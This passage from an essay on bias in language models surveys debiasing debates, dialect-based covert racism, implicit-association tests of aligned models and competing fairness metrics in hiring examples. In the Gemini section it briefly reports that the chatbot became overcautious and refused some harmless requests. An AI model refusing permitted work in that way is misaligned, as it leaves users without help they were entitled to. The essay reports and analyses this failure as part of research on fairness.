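Bryson also had a political objection. Fashion, necessity, newspaper editors and bodies such as the Académie française have all changed language, and in *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?* (2016) she asks whether people want technology companies to set the new norms. She called the debiasing proposal a source of "injected subliminal cultural change" and preferred to give people measurements of bias so that they could change their culture deliberately, a position close to the mirror argument. In the later FAQ, she adds that AI will improve along with society as long as developers keep updating the embeddings, but the 2016 draft had warned that companies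 often switch learning off once a product is in use. A co-author of the debiasing paper took the opposite view in Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), arguing that gender bias is easier to remove from algorithms than from people.

### What the published version kept

The version that *Science* published in April 2017 omits much of this argument. Caliskan and colleagues dropped the claim that bias is identical to meaning and wrote instead that the contexts of words capture much of what people mean by meaning. They also dropped the old job advertisements and the criticism of debiasing, and described the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues as complementary to their own.

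The article keeps a shorter version of the positive proposal. It recommends fairness rules for decisions and systems built from separate modules, in which one module learns statistical patterns and another is explicitly instructed in appropriate conduct.

The cuts could reflect second thoughts or just a shorter format. In a later comment on her post announcing the draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, Bryson wrote that she thought all three were "slightly mortified by bits of" it, and said the journal's reviewers and editors had taught her a great deal. Narayanan, at least, had not given up the central idea. In *Biased bots*, Princeton Engineering's news item about the article, he advised against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" the biases in language and recommended an explicit way to determine what is acceptable.

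### Two meanings of "blindness"

The draft's name for debiasing, "fairness through blindness", comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), though according to a footnote the draft uses it slightly differently. Dwork and colleagues studied decisions about individuals, such as which credit card a bank advertises to someone visiting its website. For them, blindness means ignoring protected attributes such as sex or race. They reject it because other data can serve as proxies for those attributes. In one study, researchers had predicted whether men on Facebook were gay from the sexual orientation of their male friends, so deleting the field where users state their orientation hides very little.

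Awareness, for Dwork and colleagues, means knowing which people are alike for the purpose of the decision. They express this as a distance d(x, y) between any two people, where 0 means that the decision gives no reason to distinguish them. A fair program M then has to satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the difference between what the program does with the two people. For a loan that a bank either grants or refuses, D can be the difference between the applicants' chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. The distances should be public, and a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose them. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying such distances is one of the hardest parts of the scheme.

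Hard debiasing weakens stereotypes about jobs but still lets a hiring program detect an applicant's gender from a CV, so it isn't blind in Dwork's sense. Deleting gender from the CV hides the applicant's gender but leaves the stereotypes in place. Both methods can fail when other information acts as a proxy for gender.

The remedies are also more alike than their vocabulary suggests. Dwork and colleagues constrain the decision and leave the data as it is, which is roughly what the 2016 draft recommends. But their rule defines exactly what counts as a violation, while the draft acknowledges that its approach "doesn't lend itself to a straightforward algorithmic formulation".

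### Safeguards that nobody adds

One worry is that the people who reuse a representation won't add any rules. Schmidt (2016), replying to the draft in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, thought it might be saying that debiasing should happen when someone uses the vectors, not when a developer distributes them. Schmidt, whose 2015 blog post had anticipated the debiasing method, accepted that biased vectors are sometimes useful, but he thought that if debiasing were left to users, "in most cases no one would do it". He argued that nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine should be debiased, and that telling engineers to consult one first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing.

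Schmidt gave no data for his prediction about engineers, but scale is a reason to agree with him. One developer can correct an embedding before a thousand companies download it, while correction at the point of use requires a thousand separate decisions. However, a developer who distributed only a hard-debiased embedding would also have passed its flaws on to everyone.

The knowledge a system keeps can also affect its output when it makes no decision that a rule would obviously cover. The draft describes a simple program that rates a film review by adding up how close each word lies to pleasant and unpleasant words. Because European American names lie closer to pleasant words, a review that mentions a character called Brad would score higher than the same review with Jamal instead. A rule against racial discrimination in hiring or lending wouldn't cover this program. Somebody would first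 have to suspect that it has a racial bias, and then test it.

### What happens when developers correct the answers

Developers have since used behavioural correction on a very large scale, as their main way of correcting language models. A base model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text and picks up the associations in it. Developers then train it further on answers that people prefer, a stage usually called alignment. This also changes the numbers inside the model, so it separates perception from action less neatly than the 2016 draft described. The aim is still to change the model's answers, without trying to erase the associations.

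Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the idealised result of a common form of this training. The aligned model produces an answer x with a probability proportional to

base(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where base(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is a score for how much raters like the answer, and β sets how closely the training keeps the model to its original probabilities. Suppose a base model completes a sentence with a stereotype 40% of the time and with something neutral 60% of the time, and that the neutral answer scores one point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of the neutral answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the stereotype falls to about 8%. If the two answers had the same score, the stereotype would stay at 40%. In this idealised picture, a bias that the scores don't penalise survives untouched.

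Dialect is something that raters could easily overlook. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method that linguists use to study attitudes, in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. They gave language models short texts in African American English or in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, so that one had "they be feelin too real" where the other had "they feel too real". For each adjective, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", they computed the average over the pairs of

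log [ P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English) ]

which is positive when the model links the adjective more strongly to African American English.

Hofmann and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The newer models gave largely favourable adjectives when asked about Black people directly, but when the only cue was dialect, the adjectives included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". The researchers found these dialect stereotypes more negative than any recorded in surveys of Americans going back to 1933.

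The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard English. In a murder case where the sentence was either life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of standard English. No court works like this, and the differences are a few percentage points, but the text was unrelated to the crime, so a fair model should show no difference.

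Training on human preferences had reduced open stereotypes but not the ones triggered by dialect. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. The draft's objection to debiasing, that prejudice can return through proxies, therefore also applies to correcting behaviour, which failed here because dialect served as a proxy.

These models are now old. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a related gap in eight aligned models, across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Models such as GPT-4 showed little bias on standard tests that ask about it openly. The team then gave the models a version of the Implicit Association Test, in which the model had to put one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each word in a list that mixed home and work. They scored the answers as

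(share of Julia's words about home) + (share of Ben's words about work) − 1

which is 0 when the names don't matter and 1 when every word follows the stereotype. If six of Julia's eight words are about home and six of Ben's eight are about work, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The models showed stereotypes in all four categories.

In a second test, the models had to make decisions. For example, a model might write short profiles of Julia and Ben, then assign one to lead a workshop on management and the other a workshop on weddings. The models tended to give Ben the management workshop. They also tended to recommend people with Caucasian names for supervisory jobs and people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical ones. Scores on the word test predicted these choices better than a measure based on the models' embeddings.

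A forced choice exaggerates small leanings, as when a translator has to pick a single pronoun. Bai and colleagues found that choices between two people revealed more bias than separate judgments of each. This difference may help explain why the 2026 experiment with Chilean surnames found strong associations but almost no effect on applicants' scores. Forced choices are still realistic, since an employer with one vacancy has to choose between candidates.

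The practical weakness of the awareness position is that a rule covers only the situations its writers thought of. Karvonen and Marks' instructions not to discriminate had the same weakness, since they were no longer enough once the hiring task became more realistic.

### When treating groups alike is the mistake

A rule can also apply where it shouldn't. In February 2024, users asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for the American founding fathers produced similar anachronisms. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where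 it clearly shouldn't. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

The same tuning is reasonable when someone asks for a person walking a dog, because the request leaves the person's appearance open. It is less suitable for a German soldier in 1943, because the nationality and date narrow down what the soldier would have looked like. The 2016 draft had said that remedies must fit the application, but Gemini applied one remedy to all of them. So the case counts against careless correction of behaviour more than against correcting behaviour as such. It also shows that a model whose knowledge is left intact, as the draft advised, can still produce inaccurate output if a rule overrides that knowledge.

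Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see the Gemini pictures as a symptom of researchers' wider tendency to count any difference in treatment as unfair. They also cite Claude's answer that the military's fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini's suggestion of Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rested on the assumption that a fair model treats groups alike.

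"Fairness through Difference Awareness: Measuring Desired Group Discrimination in LLMs" defines difference awareness as the ability to treat groups differently where that is appropriate, and measures it with eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. One legal question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. Another asks which headgear a clothing shop that bans hats may forbid its employees to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law treats the two differently because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

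Two scores summarise the answers:

difference awareness = A / (all questions where the groups differ)

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out the group that differs, and W is the number on which it distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. The contextual awareness score prevents a model from doing well by distinguishing between groups on every question. A model that always picked one group, and picked correctly where the groups differ, would have A = 1,000 and W = 1,000, so it would score a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

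Tests of ten models showed that difference awareness is distinct from what older benchmarks measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias can weaken this awareness. For example, asking a model to reconsider its answer and avoid bias can push it away from a factually correct answer towards one that treats the groups the same.

Half of the benchmarks test facts and half test values, and the ones that test values are open to dispute. One includes a question about whether there should be a greater effort to increase the share of Black or white Americans among management analysts, and "no additional effort" counts as a wrong answer. Many people would give that answer because they oppose affirmative action, not because they are unaware of any difference. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values. They advise people to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not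 to average the scores.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models may score low because they fall back on equal treatment as the easier answer, not necessarily because they lack the relevant knowledge. They split the task in two, so that a model first decides whether group membership should matter and then answers the question. They tested this on ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, and the four benchmarks about values. It gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The other methods tested included a prompt with worked examples from the same benchmark.

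A model can raise that score by distinguishing between groups more often, so a higher score alone doesn't prove better judgment. Zhang and colleagues also looked inside some of the models and found units whose activity changed most when a prompt stated that groups should be treated differently, and others whose activity changed most when it stated that they should be treated alike. Switching off the first kind lowered difference awareness by about 17% on average, and switching off the second lowered correct equal treatment by about 35%, far more than switching off random units did. This suggests that the models represent both principles and fail partly because they apply the wrong one.

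However, when Zhang and colleagues corrected a model's decision about whether groups should count as different, its final answers sometimes stayed the same or got worse.

### Predicting what people do and what they approve of

The case for awareness assumes that a system with corrected behaviour can still describe the world accurately when someone needs it to, as the researcher with the old job advertisements does. Shapira and colleagues tested a similar assumption in games rather than with social stereotypes. They compared how well base models and their aligned counterparts predicted 10,050 decisions by real people, using 120 pairs in which both models came from the same developer.

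The people had played four kinds of game over several rounds. In one, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each delay. In another, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. The other two were negotiations over a price and repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The researchers gave each model the history of a game, read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible next moves, and correlated these with what the person did.

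The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The way the researchers presented the games doesn't explain this advantage, because base models still won about five times as often as aligned ones when both received identical prompts, in plain text or in a chat format. The result reversed in single-round games, where aligned models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. Aligned models also won 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Even in bargaining, they predicted better in the first round (61 to 32), though base models did better from the second round on (82 to 4).

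Shapira and colleagues argue that raters reward cooperative and fair answers, so aligned models expect people to behave as people think they should. This expectation works for simple one-off decisions, where behaviour is often close to what theory recommends. It works badly once players have a history and start to bluff, retaliate or bear grudges. Since aligned models still do better in some settings, the researchers argue that alignment changes which patterns of behaviour a model expresses rather than destroying its knowledge of them.

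The distinction may not help someone who uses only the aligned model very much, because the model's knowledge matters only if it reaches the output. The 2016 draft objected that debiasing an embedding gives a system an incomplete picture of the world, and correcting behaviour can likewise make a model's description of the world incomplete. How far this extends to social bias is uncertain. None of the games concerned gender or race, and all 120 pairs were open models, since developers of closed models seldom release the base version. A researcher who wants to know what employers in 1950 thought of women engineers would still have reason to compare an aligned model's answer with a base model's, and both with the advertisements.

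## The standard of correctness: the world as it is or as it should be

A historian who asks a language model what employers in 1950 thought of women engineers wants an accurate account of their views. An employer who uses a model to choose engineers today may not want it to reflect present conditions if they are unfair. Both might complain that a model is biased, but they would be judging it by different standards.

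The correction argument needs a defensible standard to correct towards, and the mirror argument needs a standard for the model to be faithful to. For predictions about people, the mirror argument's standard is usually a set of records, such as who got hired, who repaid a loan or who passed an exam. How far people trust those records largely determines which outputs they count as biased.

### Whether to trust the records

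In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace many disagreements about fair algorithms to researchers' unstated assumptions. They separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the data that stand in for them. A college might want persistent students, for example, but it can't observe persistence directly, so it uses a questionnaire score. Anyone who claims the college treats applicants correctly must therefore assume something about how well the scores reflect persistence.

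One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data closely reflect people's real differences. Another, "we're all equal", is that groups are alike overall in the qualities that matter. Someone who accepts the second assumption will attribute a gap between groups in the data to something other than a real difference, such as a faulty test. Friedler and colleagues cite research on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, which found that verbal questions worked differently for African American students. That finding casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

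"We're all equal" can also mean that the college should treat the groups as equal even though they may really differ by the time people apply, because those differences come from things outside applicants' control, such as the quality of a neighbourhood school. Friedler and colleagues use one name for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but evidence about people's abilities could refute only the first reading.

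Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the data are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly will also treat similar people similarly. They also prove that if the groups are equal, a rule that gives them similar outcomes won't create a difference between them. They show that each rule can fail without its assumption. Equal outcomes disadvantage the better-performing group when the groups really differ, and treating similar records alike carries any exaggerated difference in the records into the outcomes.

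Even with accurate data, the first rule is hard to follow exactly. If the only possible answers are yes and no, some pair of nearly identical applicants must get different answers. Dwork and colleagues' version avoids this by comparing applicants' chances of approval instead of their final answers.

### Ninety jobs for two hundred applicants

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 90 jobs, and the records label 60 of the men and 30 of the women qualified. A program that predicts the labels perfectly selects those 90 people. An employer who wants equal shares instead hires 45 men and 45 women, rejecting 15 men labeled qualified and accepting 15 women labeled unqualified. Judged by the records, this is 30 errors in 200 decisions, or 85% accuracy.

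Researchers have turned these two outcomes into competing criteria. Demographic parity requires the same hiring rate for both groups:

P(hired | man) = P(hired | woman)

The perfect predictor fails this test, with rates of 60% and 30%, while equal shares pass it with 45% for each group. Equalized odds compares only people who have the same label:

P(hired | labelled qualified, man) = P(hired | labelled qualified, woman)

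P(hired | labelled unqualified, man) = P(hired | labelled unqualified, woman)

The perfect predictor passes because it hires everyone labelled qualified and nobody labelled unqualified. Hiring equal shares of women and men fails because the employer hires all 30 of the women labelled qualified but only 45 of the 60 men (75%), and 15 of the 70 women labelled unqualified (21%) but none of the 40 men.

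Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that each criterion depends on an assumption about the labels. Demographic parity makes sense if the label shouldn't decide who deserves the job, either because it was measured badly or because it reflects a historical injustice that the employer doesn't want to repeat. Equalized odds assumes that differences in the label justify hiring the groups at different rates.

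Whether the 30 departures from the records are errors depends on whether the records are accurate. If they are, 15 qualified men lost jobs to 15 unqualified women. But suppose 45 people in each group are actually qualified, and the records overrate 15 men and underrate 15 women. Then a predictor that matches the records perfectly makes 30 errors, and checking its answers against the records would not reveal them.

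Equal shares would then give the right number of hires from each group, but not necessarily the right people. An employer who knows only the labels has to choose 45 of the 60 men labelled qualified at random, and fill 15 places at random from the 70 women labelled unqualified. On average this gives about 34 qualified men and 33 qualified women, or 67 in all. The perfect predictor hires all 45 qualified men and 30 of the qualified women, or 75 in all. Even an employer who is sure that the groups are equal therefore needs better information about individuals. *Privilege Scores* (2025) proposes a measure that would identify which individuals a correction should reach.

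Demographic parity also doesn't require that anyone benefit. An employer could satisfy it by hiring 30 men and 30 women, so that 30 men lose out and no additional woman gets a job. Weerts and colleagues note that some correction methods produce equality by taking benefits away from the better-off group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this "levelling down" and proposes minimum standards instead. In the hiring example, the program might have to find at least a set share of the qualified people in each group.

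### Gaps larger than the real difference

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, asked which criteria stop a program from exaggerating a difference between groups. Their term "disparity amplification" means something different from amplification in the image and translation studies, because it compares a program's output with people's real qualities and not with the training data. In the hiring example, a program amplifies the disparity if

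|P(hired | man) − P(hired | woman)| > |P(really qualified | man) − P(really qualified | woman)|

Nobody can observe the right-hand side directly, so its value has to be assumed. It is 30 percentage points if the records are accurate and zero if the groups are equal.

If the records are accurate, equalized odds prevents a hiring program from amplifying the gap in qualifications between men and women. Suppose 60% of the men and 30% of the women are labelled qualified, and the program hires a share h of the people labelled qualified and a share f of the rest. Equalized odds requires h and f to be the same for men and women. The program then hires 0.6h + 0.4f of the men and 0.3h + 0.7f of the women, a difference of 0.3(h − f). Since h and f are both between 0 and 1, this difference can't exceed the 30-point gap in the labels. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the program hires 52% of the men and 31%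 of the women, a gap of 21 points.

If the groups are equal, that same program amplifies the disparity, because any gap in its outputs is larger than the real gap of zero. Only demographic parity then rules out amplification. But if the groups do differ, enforcing parity limits accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz prove that accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can then be at most one minus half the real gap. For a real gap of 0.30, the limit is 0.85, which equal shares achieve in the example.

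A third criterion, predictive parity, requires men and women who are hired to be equally likely to be qualified, and likewise for those who are rejected. This doesn't prevent amplification under either assumption. A program could hire 80 men, 56 of them labelled qualified, and 20 women, 14 of them labelled qualified. In both groups, 70% of those it hires and 20% of those it rejects have the label, but the hiring gap between men and women is 60 points, twice the gap in the records.

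| Men and women hired | Gap (percentage points) | Amplifies if the records are accurate | Amplifies if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 | 30 | No | Yes |
| 52 and 31 | 21 | No | Yes |
| 45 and 45 | 0 | No | No |
| 80 and 20 | 60 | Yes | Yes |

Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. They propose a compromise that assumes a fraction α of the recorded gap is real and limits the program's gap to that fraction. If two thirds of the 30-point gap is real, for example, the limit is 20 points, so the program may hire 55 men and 35 women. People can then argue about the value of α instead of choosing between two extremes, but somebody still has to estimate it without being able to see people's real qualities.

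A program that selects equal shares of each group avoids amplification under both assumptions, but it can still be badly unfair. If half of each group is qualified, a program that is right about every man and wrong about every woman hires half of each group. Yeom and Tschantz therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. They deliberately provide no algorithm for making a program pass, because they think that would treat the symptom rather than the cause.

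### Equal at birth or equal now

The claim that groups are equal may mean that they have equal abilities now, or that they would have had equal abilities in a fairer society. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes the potential people are born with from the abilities they have developed by the time they apply.

In an example from Reuben Binns, women have worse records of repaying loans than men. One explanation is that lenders are more lenient with men who pay late, so the records make equally reliable women look worse. Another is that women are more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder. If the second explanation is right, the records are accurate, and the question is whether the circumstances behind them are unjust.

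People disagree about which circumstances are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust if the people affected aren't responsible for it. By that standard, children whose parents read them bedtime stories gain an unjust advantage over children whose parents don't. Others think parents never act unjustly by reading to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and leads to differences between groups. John Rawls's theory allows some inequalities from differences in natural talent, provided that social class doesn't shape them and the worst-off benefit. A college that wanted to correct only for injustice would have to choose among these views.

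Even when people agree that an injustice caused a gap between groups, that may not settle whether the groups should receive equal outcomes. Hertweck and colleagues consider the rule that groups should receive equal outcomes if and only if they have equal potential and either injustice or faulty measurement has produced the gap between them. They reject it as a general rule after considering two counterexamples. They also note that Mitchell and colleagues define societal bias by comparing the world as it is with the world "as it should and could be" but never define the second.

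### Metrics that preserve bias and metrics that transform it

In 2020 England could not hold its A-level exams, which decide university places, because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to award grades. The algorithm adjusted pupils' grades to fit their schools' past results, so a strong pupil at a school with weak results could get a lower grade than she deserved. This happened disproportionately to poorer and ethnic minority pupils. After a public outcry, the pupils received higher grades based on their teachers' predictions.

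Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) stress in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that the algorithm worked as designed. It reproduced a historical pattern, and correcting the grades did nothing about the inequality that had held some schools back. They think many fairness metrics have a similar weakness. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a program that perfectly predicts the labels in its data would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. In the hiring example, the program that hires 60 men and 30 women satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, so equalized odds is bias preserving and demographic parity is bias transforming.

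Wachter and colleagues applied this definition to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias preserving. Eleven of these treat the labels as true and compare errors, accuracy or scores between groups. A perfect predictor makes no errors, so it satisfies all eleven however unequal the labels are. The other two forbid the program from using an attribute such as sex directly, and a perfect predictor satisfies them only if it can predict perfectly without using that attribute. The seven bias-transforming metrics include Dwork and colleagues' rule about similar people and counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a decision would change if the person belonged to a different group.

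Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people in fields with a history of injustice. These metrics require the decision-maker to choose which inequalities to accept, whereas bias-preserving metrics carry over those in the records without anyone having to consider them. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems*, Wachter calls bias-transforming metrics "a roadmap for societal change". Her team still considers bias-preserving metrics useful for testing a system or for making decisions where existing inequalities are acceptable.

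Despite its name, a bias-preserving metric allows a program to copy the inequality in the records but doesn't require it to. A lottery that gave each of the 200 applicants a 45% chance of a job, for example, would satisfy equalized odds without preserving any of that inequality. The pressure to copy comes from the pursuit of accuracy, because the more closely a program predicts the labels, the less it can depart from them. The metrics still don't protect against injustice, but choosing equalized odds is not by itself a decision to preserve existing inequality.

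"Bias transforming" is even less clear, since it covers everything left over. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) objects that the term's technical meaning isn't obvious. For example, Wachter and colleagues class Dwork and colleagues' rule as bias transforming, but Friedler and colleagues place it with the methods that assume the data are accurate. The rule could fit either category, depending on where its measure of similarity comes from. It will carry over whatever is in a bank's past repayment records if the bank calculates similarity from them, but it may not if a regulator designs a measure that adjusts for unequal opportunities.

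Conditional demographic parity, the metric that Wachter and colleagues favour, involves similar choices. It requires equal rates among people who are alike in some respect, such as loan applicants who earn similar salaries. If women earn less because of discrimination, a bank that compares only people with the same salary will miss the effect of that discrimination on its lending. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning on the label gives equalized odds, so the same formula can preserve or transform bias depending on the conditions chosen. They concede that developers could deliberately pick conditions that make their systems look good, and they want developers to publish the conditions along with summary statistics so that regulators and the people affected can challenge them.

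Transforming bias can also harm the people it is meant to help. If a bank gave loans to men and women at equal rates regardless of income, some women whose pay is low, perhaps unjustly, would receive loans they couldn't repay. Wachter and colleagues warn that this could bankrupt more people in a disadvantaged group and worsen inequality.

Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, object more fundamentally to equal rates in hiring. They argue that requiring a program to produce them works like a quota, because it deliberately understates differences in qualifications and gives up the individual applicant's right to equal treatment. They would rather help people gain qualifications, for example through reserved training places, or remove hiring criteria that exclude people without good reason. They also see little point in using machine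 learning where the gaps are large, since an employer who has already decided the result could use a simple quota.

Poe and El Mestari accuse people who assume that "we're all equal" of a fallacy, inferring that the world is a certain way because it ought to be. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims, without evidence, that 45 men and 45 women in the example are qualified. It doesn't apply to someone who accepts that the groups differ and thinks the employer should compensate for the causes of the difference. An employer who trusts the records and treats their labels as qualifications, without checking who assigned them and how, also assumes a fact about people that nobody observed.

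### When an accurate generalization counts against someone

Now suppose that everyone agrees the records are accurate. 60% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified, but the employer doesn't know which ones. The employer gives all the applicants a test that 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people pass, regardless of gender. The probability that a man who passes is qualified is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

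and for a woman who passes it is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

Both estimates are correct, although the man and the woman did equally well. If the employer hires only people who are at least 70% likely to be qualified, it hires every man who passes and no women. The hiring rates are then 56% for men and 0% for women, a gap nearly twice the real difference of 30 points, even though the employer believes nothing false.

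Most people would object to that result, but philosophers disagree about whether the accurate generalization is itself at fault. Tamar Szabó Gendler, in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), describes how the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a private club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Gendler argues that people in a society structured by race must either ignore accurate information about which groups tend to hold which positions, and so know less, or absorb it and then work to suppress the associations it creates. The dispute over whether to debias an embedding or only govern its use involves a similar choice.

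Katherine Puddifoot doubts that the choice is usually so hard. In *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017), she draws on psychological research to argue that stereotypes often make people worse at judging individuals, even when the stereotypes reflect real differences between groups. Franklin's story supports her, since the club's attendants wore uniforms and a more attentive guest would have noticed that he wasn't one of them. But her reply doesn't cover the employer with the test, who has used all the available evidence correctly.

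Jessie Munton's argument in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) comes closer to that case. She points out that people who believe a statistic also make assumptions about where else it applies, and that these can be wrong even if the statistic is correct. It may be true that 30% of the women who applied this year are qualified, perhaps because a local college admitted few women to the relevant course. Someone who treats this as a fact about women in general, or about next year's applicants, is mistaken. A company makes the same mistake if it trains a model on one city's records and uses it for years in other cities. This criticism should appeal even to people who care only about accuracy, because it doesn't depend on a view about justice.

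Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that a belief about someone based on race can wrong that person even when the evidence seems to support it. One of her examples is believing, because of a diner's race, that he will tip badly. In related work she argues that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), opposes letting morality change the standards of evidence and thinks the ordinary standards can explain what is wrong with such beliefs. For instance, a statistic about tipping may justify thinking that a bad tip is likely without justifying the belief that this particular diner will leave one.

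This debate applies only loosely to models. A hiring program produces a probability, and perhaps nobody at the company holds any belief about the applicant. If using the program wrongs her, the wrong probably lies in how the company treats her, which raises a separate question about whether decision-makers have a duty not to compound earlier injustices. Munton's point applies more easily, because developers can check whether a pattern still holds where and when a company wants to use it.

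### Who may set the ideal

*Justice After Identity*, a 2026 draft by W. Russell Neuman, argues that every allegation of bias relies on some conception of justice, and that the word "bias" hides which one. The possible standards include equal treatment, proportional shares, individual desert, repair for past wrongs, need and overall welfare.

These standards lead to different answers about the 90 jobs. Equal treatment of people with the same record supports hiring 60 men and 30 women, while proportional shares support hiring 45 of each. Someone concerned with desert might ask whether the qualified women had overcome greater obstacles. Need could favour applicants with no other income, whatever their gender. An employer who learns only that the hiring program is "biased" doesn't know which of these standards to aim for. Neuman therefore wants researchers to describe a model's moral commitments,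 such as whose welfare it gives weight to and whether it distinguishes disadvantage from personal responsibility, instead of rating it on a single scale from biased to unbiased.

A model that seems fair because its outputs regularly refer to rights, tolerance and inclusion may also reflect the professional norms of the people who wrote and rated its training material. Those norms may be good, but calling the model unbiased would treat one moral outlook as the neutral standard for judging all others.

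Neuman suggests testing models with invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a specified income, level of health and level of opportunity. If a model changes its decision when familiar racial or religious names replace the invented ones, it is responding to the names rather than to who is worse off. The test could reveal inconsistency without requiring agreement about justice, but it couldn't show which consistent answer is right, since a model that always favoured the richest group would also pass.

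*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) concludes that the choice of criterion depends on a society's values. But people in the same society disagree, and a majority vote doesn't fully settle the matter because, as Neuman notes, a population can strongly support a discriminatory policy. Leaving the choice to developers raises Bryson's objection that technology companies would set everyone's norms. Changing the training data to include neglected groups still requires someone to decide how much weight each group gets. Neuman would let models give advice but leave authority with accountable institutions and the people affected. Wachter and colleagues expect courts and legislators to make the final decisions about which disparities are acceptable. Some governments have begun to write rules about whether a model's output must be truthful or neutral.

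A company that hires 60 men and 30 women by following the labels in its records has chosen those labels as its standard, and it should be able to explain why they deserve that trust. Dwork and colleagues' demand that the measure of similarity be public applies here too, since an applicant can challenge past managers' ratings only if she knows the company relies on them.

Some outputs are wrong by any of the usual standards, so developers can correct them before people agree on an ideal. The program that hires 80 men and 20 women exaggerates the difference between the groups, whether the records are accurate or the groups are actually equal. The résumés that ChatGPT wrote in 2024 portrayed women as younger than men in the same occupation, which matched neither the actual workforce nor any usual idea of a fair one.

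## Changing society: the argument that the model is the wrong target

People who agree on a standard can still disagree about what to change to meet it. Suppose everyone thinks a company should hire men and women at similar rates, but its program recommends twice as many men because twice as many men are qualified. The mirror argument's last premise is that the remedy belongs where the fault lies, which implies that critics should look at whatever left fewer women qualified and leave the program alone.

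Two groups of writers argue for correcting society before models. One group wants models to stay accurate, either because an accurate model can expose discrimination or because changing an algorithm cannot undo past inequality. The other wants to change institutions such as schools and police forces, and regards debiasing as a distraction from that work.

### Using algorithms to find discrimination

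It is hard to prove that a manager discriminated, because managers can lie and may not know their own reasons. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that a hiring program can make proof easier. Nobody can tell what such a program will do just by reading its code, but an investigator can run it, change one detail of an application and see whether the score changes, which isn't possible with a manager's judgment.

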